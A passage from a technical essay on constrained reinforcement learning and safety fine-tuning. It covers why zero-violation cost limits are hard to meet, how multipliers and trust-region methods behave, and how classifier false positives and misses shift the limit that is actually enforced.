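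Clipping may not account for the whole difference, because on Llama the RePO run used a learning rate 2.5 times that of the Safe RLHF run. RePO also did not meet its own constraint, since 4% to 9% of its responses still had positive costs. GPT-4o's lower figures come mostly from other prompts, so they do not directly measure the cost model's errors.

### Cancellation across episodes and budgets

Violations can offset each other even when no cost is negative. This happens when researchers subtract the limit from each policy's cost and then add up the differences. Over K training episodes, a learner's cumulative violation in this sense is

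Σ (J_c(π_k) − d), summed over k = 1, …, K.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the learner alternates each episode between a careless policy, which is unsafe 10% of the time, and a cautious one that is never unsafe. The careless policy is 0.05 over the limit and the cautious one is 0.05 under it, so the differences sum to zero over 1,000 episodes. If negative differences are counted as zero, the sum is 500 × 0.05 = 25.

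The unclipped sum divided by K is the expected amount by which a policy picked at random from the run exceeds the limit, so it is the right measure for an engineer who will deploy such a random mixture. It is a poor measure if the engineer wants every policy in the run to meet the limit, or will deploy the last policy, which in this example could be the careless one.

The same problem arises when one policy has to work under several budgets. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on multi-step tasks, each with a budget of text tokens, calls to other software, or steps. The researchers point out that if one constraint covers all budgets together, an agent can exceed the tight ones and make up for it on the generous ones. For example, suppose an agent has 10 steps for half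 of its tasks and 50 for the rest, and uses 20 every time. Its average use is below the average budget of 30, but it exceeds the budget on every 10-step task. One of their training methods therefore tracks how often the agent exceeds each budget separately, and raises the penalty only for the budgets it often exceeds.

### How an average hides the spread

An average limit can also make a single policy behave erratically. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between stopping, which earns nothing and ends the episode, and continuing, which earns 1. The aim is to earn as much as possible, but no more than 1 in total. If the limit applies to the average and the agent has no memory, its best policy is to continue with probability 1/(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is close to 1, this probability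 is about one half, so about half of the episodes earn nothing and about a quarter exceed the limit, while the average is exactly 1. An agent that remembers what it has earned can continue once and then stop, earning exactly 1 every time. Both policies are optimal under the average limit.

To rule out the erratic policy, Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the expected excess over a budget b:

E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ 0,

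where C is now the total cost of an episode. This is the same clipping as in RePO, applied to whole episodes and to a budget that can be positive. Since the excess is never negative, the constraint holds only if the probability of exceeding b is zero. Costs below b carry no penalty, and unusually cheap episodes cannot pay for expensive ones.

The paper's method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), gives the agent a running record of its remaining budget so it can become more careful as the budget runs out. It also predicts the whole distribution of future costs instead of only the average, because the expected excess depends on the upper part of that distribution. During training, the budget varies at random between 0 and 30, so an engineer can choose a budget afterwards without retraining.

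To isolate the effect of the constraint, the researchers trained a variant that limits the average cost but is otherwise identical to UCP. The table compares this variant with UCP at a budget of 25 on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In PointGoal1 a simple robot travels to a series of goals, and in PointButton1 it presses buttons.

| Task | What the constraint limits | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
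|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Average cost | 25.9 | 23.7 | 35.2% | 43.7 |
| PointGoal1 | Excess over budget | 25.4 | 12.0 | 7.7% | 31.7 |
| PointButton1 | Average cost | 17.8 | 27.7 | 44.4% | 45.8 |
| PointButton1 | Excess over budget | 13.4 | 15.7 | 18.1% | 42.5 |

In PointGoal1, the variant's average cost met its limit, but its cost exceeded 25 in more than a third of episodes. Limiting the excess made this far less common and lowered the return by only 2%. In PointButton1, the return fell by a quarter, but the comparison is harder to interpret because the variant missed even its own limit, with an average cost of 27.7. UCP's constraint strictly requires eliminating the excess, which UCP did not do in either task.

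Two policies can look almost equally safe by their average cost and how often they exceed the budget, yet differ greatly in how far they exceed it. In PointCircle2, where the robot earns reward for circling inside a boundary, UCP had an average cost of 5.0, and a version trained for that one budget with a limit on average cost had 4.5. Both went over budget in 0.2% of episodes. In those episodes, UCP's cost averaged 26 and the other version's averaged 300. These figures are rough, since 0.2% of 5,000 test episodes is only about ten.

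When costs are non-negative and the budget is zero, a constraint on average cost is identical to a constraint on cost in excess of the budget. The excess over zero is the cost itself, and the average can be zero only if no episode is unsafe.

### Limiting how often violations occur

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome and accepts that it will sometimes happen. It has the form

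P(C > τ) ≤ α,

where τ is the largest acceptable cost and α is the share of cases allowed to exceed it. If every unsafe episode costs exactly 1, this is the same as limiting the expected cost to α, for any τ between 0 and 1. The policy that is unsafe in 1 episode of 100 satisfies a chance constraint with α = 0.05. The two kinds of limit come apart when some violations cost more than others.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) apply a chance constraint to fine-tuning language models on example answers, not to reinforcement learning. Teaching a model a new task can make it less likely to respond safely to dangerous prompts. To measure this, they take a set of such prompts with safe reference answers and compute Δ_i, the drop in each reference answer's log-probability since fine-tuning began. The constraint allows at most a share α of these drops to exceed τ. In the main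 experiments, α is 0.05 and τ is 0.1, which corresponds to an answer becoming about 10% less probable.

The paper proves that a limit on the average drop would not prevent large drops in individual answers. If 5% of the answers drop by 1, which is ten times the threshold of 0.1, and the rest do not change, the average drop is only 0.05.

Counting violations directly gives gradient-based training nothing to work with, since a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never below it:

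average of max(0, 1 + β(Δ_i − τ)) ≤ α.

Any model that satisfies this also satisfies the chance constraint. But with their settings of β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the expression inside simplifies to max(0, 10Δ_i), so the condition becomes

average of max(0, Δ_i) ≤ 0.005.

In practice, the method puts a very tight limit on the average clipped drop, which is far stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. If every answer had a drop of 0.05, none would cross the threshold, but the average would be ten times the permitted value. The ramp also accounts for severity, because a drop of 1 counts ten times as much as a drop of 0.1.

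Training follows the ordinary fine-tuning gradient unless that would push the model towards breaking the constraint, in which case it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The experiments used three models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters and mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data for three tasks. The paper reports that the method consistently outperformed existing defences.

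A "violation" in this study is a drop in the probability of one particular safe answer. A model could therefore commit a violation by refusing just as firmly in different words, and could give a harmful response without committing one. The formulation also requires α to be above zero, so it controls the failure rate but doesn't guarantee zero failures.

### Whether a positive limit is acceptable

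Wagner and colleagues argue that zero is the only sensible limit in many settings, because a positive limit explicitly permits some catastrophic failure and no amount of it is acceptable. For example, a robot working beside people cannot be allowed occasional collisions.

The argument does not apply to every cost. Wagner and colleagues exempt resources, such as battery charge and wear on parts, that a robot has to use up to do anything. The tokens and steps in the experiments of Lamb and colleagues are also resources, and a budget of zero would leave their agents unable to act. In one of their reward schemes, the penalty for going over budget is never more than 1, which is the reward for completing the task. Success over budget therefore never scores below failure within it, which is sensible when the cost is tokens but would be alarming if it were injuries.

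A limit of zero may also be impossible to meet, as it was for overshoot in Pandit and colleagues' drone simulation. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method converges to the lowest attainable cost when there are finitely many states and actions. That cost is zero only if some policy never incurs any cost. Zero is also hard to reach with language models because they normally choose each token at random from a distribution that gives every token some probability. Unless the developer excludes the unlikely tokens, every harmful text has a tiny but nonzero chance of appearing.

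A cost limit of zero leaves no slack, even where zero is attainable, because no policy can have a cost below zero. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found it useful to tolerate a tiny expected excess over the limit during training. In CarGoal1, a navigation task with a car-like robot, they set the limit to zero and varied this tolerance. With no tolerance, the agent earned a return of 13.3 at an average cost of 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it earned 28.4 at a cost of 1.8. Neither agent came close to a cost of zero, but the stricter setting more than halved the return.

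A deeper problem with the argument for zero is that a small risk of an unacceptable outcome can be acceptable. People consider a fatal collision unacceptable, yet they accept a small risk of one whenever they drive. Under a strict zero limit, a policy must give up any amount of reward to remove even the smallest probability of harm. A self-driving car held to that limit would probably have to stay parked, because all driving carries some risk of a collision.

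None of these replies justifies an arbitrary limit such as the customary 25. To defend a positive limit, a developer has to say what harm one unit of cost represents, how often that harm may occur, and why the benefits justify that much harm. The developer can still aim for zero in training and use the positive limit to decide whether the resulting policy is safe enough to deploy.

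## Why training misses a zero limit even with exact costs

Training against a cost limit of zero usually leaves some violations, even when the simulator records every one. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO in Safety Gym. With a limit of 0.5 per episode, both methods brought the average cost down to 0.5. With a limit of zero, both still caused violations after training had settled. The simulator measured cost exactly, so classifier errors cannot explain these violations. They result from the mathematics of a zero limit, the way the algorithms search for a policy, and how little the algorithms can learn from rare violations.

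### A multiplier that can only rise

Theorems about the Lagrangian method usually assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy have a cost strictly below the limit. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), for example, relies on this condition to prove guarantees for language models trained under safety limits. If costs are never negative, no policy can have a cost below zero, so the condition always fails at a zero limit.

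*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) uses this condition to derive the usual bound on the correct multiplier λ*. The bound divides by the slack of a strictly safe policy, which is how far the policy's cost is below the limit. With no slack, there is no such bound, and an engineer cannot know in advance how large the multiplier might need to be.

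A zero limit also changes how the multiplier moves. With d = 0, the usual update becomes

λ ← λ + αJ_c(π),

and since J_c(π) is never negative, λ never falls. Suppose α is 0.05 and a clumsy policy early in training averages 20 violations per episode. Each update then adds 1 to λ, so after 50 such updates it is 50 higher. If the policy later stops causing violations, λ stays where it is. Under a positive limit it would come down again. Wagner and colleagues therefore find Lagrangian methods very sensitive to the starting multiplier at a zero limit. If it is too small, the policy can remain unsafe, and if it is too large, the policy can remain overcautious.

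Methods that solve a constrained problem at each update have a similar difficulty. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that its multiplier can grow towards infinity when an update cannot meet the limit, and suggests enlarging the trust region to restore Slater's condition. This works for positive limits, but with a limit of zero the condition requires a policy with a cost below zero, and no trust region contains one.

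### When a finite penalty is enough

A zero limit can still be reachable when Slater's condition fails. With finitely many states and actions, a CMDP is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear. The unknowns are the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state, and reward and cost are both weighted sums of these numbers. Duality holds for any linear program that has a solution, so a finite λ* exists even without Slater's condition. In the medical example with three answers, the model always refuses at any fixed weight above 30, so the cost is exactly zero.

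When actions are continuous, there may be no finite penalty weight that brings the cost to zero. Suppose a model can choose any level of boldness x between 0 and 1, for a reward of x and a cost of x². With a penalty weight w of at least 0.5, the reward minus the weighted cost is highest at x = 1/(2w), where the cost is 1/(4w²). The cost is 0.0025 at a weight of 10 and 0.000025 at a weight of 100, but it stays above zero at every finite weight.

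Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite penalty is enough for a broad class of deterministic control problems. The controller receives a penalty p when the system fails. If p is large enough, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much as any safe controller can. The boldness example is different because its cost can be arbitrarily small, whereas every failure in these problems carries the same penalty, reduced only by discounting.

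The later a violation comes, the more discounting shrinks the penalty p, so the larger p has to be. Suppose a car earns an extra reward of 1 by going too fast to stop before a cliff, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the crash comes 100 steps later, discounting reduces the penalty to 37% of its size, so p has to exceed about 2.7 to outweigh the reward. If the crash comes 500 steps later, p has to exceed about 150.

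The theorem describes the optimal controller, which training may not find. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

In small finite problems, an algorithm can avoid choosing a penalty. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) describes an algorithm that keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state, all starting at 0. An entry becomes −∞ if the action causes damage or can lead to a state where every action's entry is already −∞. The agent then maximises reward using only the actions whose entries are still 0. One observed violation is enough to exclude an action, so the algorithm never has to estimate how likely the damage is or decide how heavily to weigh it. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021)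 proves that an agent can learn such a table in finite expected time.

This approach requires exact costs, since a single false alarm would permanently exclude a safe action. It also requires the agent to encounter the same states repeatedly, which rarely happens with a robot's continuous sensor readings or with long texts.

If a strictly safe policy exists (Slater's condition), a learner can aim slightly below the cost limit so that small estimation errors don't push it over. When the limit is zero, it cannot aim any lower. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that, without Slater's condition, learning from data cannot in general ensure zero violation. The proof uses a problem in which many states offer two actions and only one policy satisfies the constraint, so the learner would have to identify the right action in each of those states.

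### Policies that never rule out an action

Many common types of policy cannot give an action zero probability. Wagner and colleagues trained robots with Gaussian policies, in which a neural network chooses an average motor command and the policy adds random noise from a bell curve. Suppose a robot is driving alongside an obstacle and would hit it if the noise exceeded three standard deviations in one direction. The chance of a collision is 0.13% per step, but the chance of at least one over 1,000 steps is 74%. If the robot stays far enough away that a collision would take five standard deviations, the chance over 1,000 steps falls to 0.03%. A noisy robot therefore has to stay further from hazards than a precise one, which may reduce its reward.

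For language models, it is possible to work out how fast the violation rate falls as the multiplier rises. Training usually includes a charge for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model before reinforcement learning. For a single prompt, the objective is

E[r(y) − λc(y)] − β D(π, π_ref),

where y is a response, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the size of the charge. The policy that maximises this is

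π(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now suppose all responses earn the same reward, and the cost is 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones. Every probability is multiplied by the same constant, and those of unsafe responses are also multiplied by exp(−λ/β). If v_0 is the reference model's violation rate and v is the trained model's, then

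v/(1 − v) = [v_0/(1 − v_0)] × exp(−λ/β).

The odds of an unsafe response therefore fall exponentially as λ rises. The table shows the ratio λ/β needed to reach various violation rates from a starting rate of 10%.

| Violation rate | λ/β |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 4.7 |
| 0.01% | 7.0 |
| 0.001% | 9.3 |

Each further tenfold cut in the violation rate takes about 2.3 more, and a rate of exactly zero would take an infinite multiplier. If unsafe responses earn more reward than safe ones, the multiplier has to cancel that advantage first. With β = 0.1 and a reward advantage of 1, a multiplier of 1 only keeps the violation rate at 10%, and reaching 0.1% takes about 1.47.

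In this example, deleting the unsafe responses and scaling up the probabilities of the rest gives a policy with no unsafe responses. Its divergence from the reference model is only −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, which lowers the objective by about 0.01 when β is 0.1. But no finite multiplier produces this policy. The linear-programming argument does not apply because the divergence is not linear.

A multiplier that adapts during training approaches zero slowly. Suppose training finds the best policy for each value of λ, and each update raises λ by αv. When v is small, each update then lowers it by about αv²/β, so after k updates

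1/v ≈ 1/v_0 + αk/β.

With β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, training takes roughly 200 updates to reach a violation rate of 1%, 2,000 to reach 0.1% and 20,000 to reach 0.01%, because the multiplier λ rises more slowly as violations become rarer. A developer can save time by starting with a large λ, but under a zero limit λ will never come down, even if it turns out to be too large.

### How CPO can settle on a poor policy

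CPO does not need a multiplier that builds up over time. Its weak point at a zero limit is the recovery phase, when it ignores reward until it is back within the limit. Wagner and colleagues use a two-state example to show how this can go wrong.

In the first state, the agent moves to the second state with probability p and otherwise stays out of it. Being in the second state earns a reward of 1. There, the agent takes an unsafe action with probability q and a safe one otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward is p and the expected cost is p × q. The best policy always enters the second state and never takes the unsafe action, so p = 1 and q = 0.

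Suppose p and q both start at 0.5, so the cost is 0.25. The agent can reduce the cost by behaving more safely in the room, which lowers q, or by entering less often, which lowers p. CPO does some of both because both reduce the cost immediately. It never raises p, because the same update with p left unchanged would have a lower cost and stay closer to the current policy.

The recovery phase also never ends, because the trust region keeps q, and therefore the cost, above zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action that the current policy sometimes takes. An agent that initially enters half the time can never earn more than half the available reward, even though a perfectly safe policy could earn all of it.

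The proof assumes that CPO knows the cost exactly and solves each update exactly. In practice, CPO estimates the cost from sampled episodes, so it can leave the recovery phase when no sampled episode contains a violation. Still, Wagner and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real training. On Car Circle, most of CPO's updates were at 90° or more to the direction that raises reward fastest, so they did little for reward or reduced it. In videos, the trained car drove back and forth near the centre of the circle. It rarely crossed the boundary but had not learned to drive in circles.

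### Too few violations to learn from

In Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks, the cost is 1 when the agent touches a hazard and 0 otherwise, so it carries no information about near misses. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that with such a cost, a policy that stops causing violations receives no more penalties, and training gradually loses its information about where the danger is. Wagner and colleagues saw something similar on Car Circle, where policies that had come close to zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while. They attribute this to an update rule that ignores how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe.

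Small samples make the problem worse because each policy update relies on the violation rate measured in one batch, and that estimate is right only on average. Wagner and colleagues used 20,000 steps of experience per update, which is 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. A policy that is unsafe in 1% of episodes will show no violations in 82% of such batches. The measured cost is then zero, a multiplier does not change, and the update is based almost entirely on reward. When a batch contains an unsafe episode, the measured violation rate is at least 5%, five times the true rate.

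In the extreme case, the data contain no violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) considers how to learn a policy with a total cost of zero from recordings of only safe behaviour. Every recorded cost is zero, so a learner cannot tell from the costs alone which other actions would be unsafe. The paper assumes that a written description of the safety constraint is available and uses it as a second source of information.

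### Negative limits and denser costs

He and colleagues first tried to remove the remaining violations by setting the limit below zero. With a limit of −0.1, CPO came close to zero violations, and with −1.0 it reached zero, but its reward dropped sharply. No policy can meet a negative limit, so CPO's updates mainly reduced cost instead of improving task performance. PPO-Lagrangian did no better with negative limits than with a limit of zero. He and colleagues say that a negative limit leaves its penalty relatively unchanged at each update. That explanation is somewhat surprising, since a limit of −1 should make the multiplier rise continually, even without violations. One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that a heavier penalty has no effect on batches that contain no violations.

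They then tried three costs that give feedback before the robot reaches a hazard. Each is based on how the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle changes from one step to the next.

| Cost of a step | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Distance by which the robot moves closer, or 0 if it moves away | No violations, poor reward | Almost no violations, satisfactory reward |
| 1 unless the robot moves away | No violations, very poor reward | Almost no violations, very poor reward |
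| Distance by which the robot moves closer, negative if it moves away | Violations remain | Violations remain |

The third cost fails because moving away from an obstacle cancels the cost of approaching it. Without discounting, its total over an episode is the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle at the start minus that distance at the end. A robot could drive through a hazard and still have a negative total if it ended farther from the nearest obstacle than it started.

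Since none of the hand-made costs worked well for both algorithms, He and colleagues searched for one automatically. Their method, AutoCost, adds an extra cost to the original one. A neural network with only 41 parameters calculates this extra cost from the robot's readings of nearby obstacles. The search begins with 50 random versions of the network and trains both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each. It keeps the 10% that lead to the fewest real violations, alters their parameters at random to produce the next generation, and repeats. If more than 10% reach zero violations, it keeps the ones among them with the highest reward.

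The researchers ran the search on one task, in which a simple robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The best extra cost also eliminated violations for both algorithms when they changed the task to pushing a box, replaced the hazards with pillars, or used a car-like robot. With a four-legged robot called Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, but CPO did not and failed to learn the task with or without the extra cost. The extra cost also lowered reward in the tests with different tasks and obstacles.

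The extra cost found by the search was high just outside each hazard, so it in effect created a safety margin. Neither algorithm got the combined cost down to its limit of zero, but the real violations disappeared because that limit was stricter than the researchers needed. A hand-made margin three times the normal size also eliminated violations, but with much lower reward.

These results come from average costs in simulation over five training runs, so they don't show that violations are impossible. The search needs exact costs because it ranks candidates by their real violations. It also takes a lot of compute, since each generation of 50 candidates requires 100 training runs.

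### Limiting how the agent approaches danger

Ma and colleagues replace the indicator cost with a rule that applies before anything goes wrong. They define a safety index,

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k × (rate of change of d),

where d is now the distance to an obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, and σ, n and k are positive numbers chosen by the designer. The index is high when the robot is near an obstacle or approaching it quickly. At every step, the robot has to satisfy

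φ(next state) < max(φ(current state) − η, 0),

where η is a small positive number. If the index is well below zero, the robot can do as it likes as long as the index stays below zero. If the index is above zero, the robot has to bring it down.

For example, if σ is close to 0, n = 2, k = 1 and the safe distance is 1 metre, a robot 1.5 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 1 metre per second has an index of 1 − 2.25 + 1 = −0.25, which is acceptable. At 2 metres per second, the index is 0.75, so the robot has to slow down or turn away while it still has room.

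This rule gives useful feedback at every step, including steps with no violation. The index can be negative, so a policy can satisfy the rule by a margin. The rule applies to each state separately, so safe states cannot offset unsafe ones. A neural network learns a separate multiplier for each state. A second network learns to predict how each action will change the index, so the method needs no model of the robot's physics.

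Ma and colleagues prove that a policy that starts from a suitable safe state and always obeys the rule never causes a violation. They assume that every possible starting state has at least one action that obeys the rule, and they choose σ, n and k to make this true.

In four Safety Gym tasks, Ma and colleagues' method reached zero violations after some early violations, while CPO and two Lagrangian methods never did. Some of these other methods earned more reward, partly because they drove straight through hazards. In a simulated left turn at a road junction, Ma and colleagues' method still had a cost rate of about 0.5%. They attribute this to the traffic simulator, in which other cars occasionally ran into the learner's car after it had stopped. A real car can also be hit while standing still, so an indicator that counts every collision may never reach zero, however good the policy is.

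*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes another method with a separate multiplier for each state. The method updates its predictions of reward and cost fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. Under certain conditions, it converges to a locally optimal policy. The survey reports that the method can solve zero-violation tasks in Safety Gym when the obstacles do not move.

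Both methods are easier to apply to robots than to language models. The distance to an obstacle is a natural measure of how close a robot is to danger, but there is no equally clear measure of how close a harmless answer is to a harmful one.

### Reducing cost without giving up on reward

Wagner and colleagues keep the ordinary indicator cost and change CPO's update instead. Their method, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), requires each update to achieve only part of the cost reduction that is possible within the trust region. If c_k* is the lowest cost available there, the update chooses the policy π that

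maximises J_r(π),
subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − f × (J_c(π_k) − c_k*)
and D(π_k, π) ≤ δ.

The fraction f, called the safety bias, is between 0 and 1. Suppose the current cost is 10 and the lowest available is 6. With f = 0.75, the next policy must have a cost of 7 or less, which leaves some room to increase reward. With f = 1, its cost must be 6, as with CPO.

In the example with the room, this freedom lets the agent become safer without entering less often. Suppose for simplicity that p and q can each change by up to 0.1 per update. From p = q = 0.5, the lowest cost within reach is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. CPO chooses that update, so the agent enters the room less often. With f = 0.5, the cost only has to fall from 0.25 to 0.205, so the agent can lower q to 0.4 and raise p slightly, to about 0.51.

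In finite problems, exact updates of this kind converge to the lowest attainable cost for any f above 0. If f is also below 1, Wagner and colleagues prove that the reward converges to the highest that any policy with that lowest cost can earn. The reason is that if the policies were approaching a safe one that earned too little, mixing in some of the best safe policy would improve the reward and still achieve the required fraction of the cost reduction. This argument fails at f = 1, because the mixture may not achieve the full reduction. The theorem only covers the limit, so the policy can have a small positive cost after any finite number of updates.

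The practical algorithm calculates two steps, one that raises reward as fast as possible and one that lowers cost as fast as possible, and takes a weighted average of them. It gives the cost step just enough weight to achieve the required reduction. For example, suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With f = 0.75, the average has to lower the cost by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the cost step gets a weight of 5/6. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the average always lowers the cost unless the cost gradient is zero. It also avoids lowering the reward, provided that f is below 1 and the cost step does not lower the reward.

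Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. They used f = 0.75 throughout, set the other methods' cost limits to zero, and trained each policy for 20 million steps. The table shows the safe reward, which counts unsafe episodes as zero, and the share of episodes with no violation.

| Task | SB-TRPO: safe reward | SB-TRPO: safe episodes | CPO: safe reward | CPO: safe episodes | PPO-Lagrangian: safe reward | PPO-Lagrangian: safe episodes |
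|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 | 99% | 7.5 | 86% |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 | 100% | 880 | 100% | 510 | 58% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 | 98% | −3.8 | 99% | 18 | 57% |
| Point Push | 0.33 | 79% | −1.2 | 77% | −0.29 | 59% |
| Car Push | 0.38 | 71% | −1.3 | 93% | −0.13 | 65% |
| Point Goal | 1.6 | 68% | −1.3 | 86% | 1.3 | 47% |
| Car Goal | 1.4 | 66% | −0.73 | 82% | 1.2 | 45% |

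SB-TRPO was almost always safe on the first three tasks and still earned a good reward, but between a fifth and a third of its episodes on the pushing and navigation tasks contained a violation. CPO was safer on three of those four tasks, but its reward was negative on all four. In the navigation tasks, the reward depends on progress towards the goal, so a robot that never moved would earn about zero. If it started clear of the hazards, it would presumably never touch one. CPO did worse than such a robot on both reward and safety, so the lack of a safe policy cannot explain its violations there.

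The unsafe episodes were often seriously unsafe. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO's cost averaged 18 per episode, but only 32% of episodes had any cost, so those episodes must have averaged about 56.

SB-TRPO did not have the best combination of safety and reward in every case. In the swimming task, a variant of PPO called P3O achieved a safe reward of 94 with 88% of episodes safe, while SB-TRPO achieved a safe reward of 48 with 98% of episodes safe. The comparison may also favour SB-TRPO slightly, because the researchers chose f after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, while the other methods used their default settings.

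The level of safety depends on how the algorithm estimates the effects of actions as well as on f. The results above come from a version that estimates these effects directly from sampled returns. On Point Goal, a version that used a learned value model instead, with the same f, was safe in only 51% of episodes but had a safe reward of 5.0. Raising f to 0.8 made it safe in 69% of episodes and lowered its safe reward to 1.7, close to the original version's results.

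No method was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks. A relative of CPO had the highest share of safe episodes on Point Goal, at 88%, with a safe reward of −2.2. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to problems that all the methods share, especially sparse costs and noisy gradient estimates. They recommend adding other safeguards when a policy trained with SB-TRPO is deployed.

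## How classifier bias changes the limit that is enforced

When a classifier supplies the cost, the limit applies to the measured violation rate m. Even if training meets the limit exactly, the true violation rate v can be higher or lower than the limit, depending on how often the classifier misses violations and how often it flags safe behavior.

### From the measured rate to the true rate

Take a classifier that answers yes or no, and suppose that its error rates stay the same whatever policy it judges. Write FPR for its false-positive rate and TPR for its detection rate, also known as the true-positive rate. A share v of responses is unsafe, and the classifier flags a fraction TPR of them. The other 1 − v are safe, and it flags a fraction FPR of those. Together,

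m = TPR × v + FPR × (1 − v) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)v.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this relationship to estimate how good a model's answers are when an error-prone language model grades them. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the true violation rate was 10%, and the classifier had a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The relationship gives a flagged rate of 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5%, which matches the count in that example.

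If training brings the measured rate down to exactly d, the true rate is

v = (d − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct the results of imperfect screening tests. The table applies it to two classifiers that both detect 90% of unsafe responses.

| Limit on the measured rate | True rate if FPR is 5% | True rate if FPR is 0 |
|---|---|---|
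| 20% | 17.6% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| 6% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 0 | 5.6% |
| 3% | No policy can meet the limit | 3.3% |
| 0 | No policy can meet the limit | 0 |

False positives make the enforced limit stricter than the stated one, and misses make it looser. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a policy must be perfectly safe to meet a 5% limit, because false alarms alone reach the limit. If a developer then lowers the limit to 3% to increase safety, no policy can meet it.

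The two errors cancel when v equals FPR/(FPR + miss rate). *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The classifier detected 82.5% of the vulnerable skills in a validation set and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless ones. It flagged 26.1% of skills, and the corrected estimate was 26.5%. The two figures are close because the estimated rate is near the point where the errors cancel. If only 1% of skills were vulnerable, the same classifier would flag about 6.6%. Safety training tries to reach low rates, where false positives dominate, so a classifier that looks unbiased on data with many violations can greatly overstate the violation rate when few remain.

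A developer who knows both error rates can correct the limit instead. To allow a true rate v, the limit should be d = FPR + (TPR − FPR)v. For a true rate of zero, d = FPR, which is 5% here. But the estimate of the false-positive rate has to be very accurate. If the real rate is 4%, a limit of 5% permits a true rate of about 1.2%, and if it is 6%, no policy can meet the limit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small. With a detection rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 40%, a one-percentage-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

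The formula gives a negative estimate when the measured rate is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction to study how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, and it sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable when the cause is a small sample. But if the measured rate stays below the false-positive rate during training, this suggests that the error rates have changed. For example, the policy may have moved to a kind of safe response that the classifier rarely flags.

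### Three classifiers under a zero limit

A classifier's false-positive rate is an average over many kinds of response, and under a zero limit, the differences in that rate between kinds matter more than the average. The table shows how often three hypothetical classifiers would flag each response in the earlier example, where the model can refuse a medical question, answer it carefully or answer it boldly, and may also have a harmless answer available.

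| Response | Reward | True harm rate | Classifier A flags | Classifier B flags | Classifier C flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless answer | 0.55 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Careful answer | 0.6 | 2% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Bold answer | 1 | 20% | 22% | 22% | 0 |

Classifier A has the same error rates on all responses, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The measured violation rate therefore cannot fall below 5%, so a limit of zero is infeasible and the multiplier rises for as long as training continues. In practice, engineers cap the multiplier, and in effect choose a fixed penalty weight without meaning to. With only the original three responses available, the model gives the bold answer if the cap is below about 2.6, gives the careful one if it is between 2.6 and 35, and refuses if it is higher.

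Classifier B never flags a refusal, so the zero limit is now feasible, but only for a policy that refuses everything. The harmless answer no longer helps, because classifier B flags it one time in twenty and a zero limit allows no false alarms, however rare.

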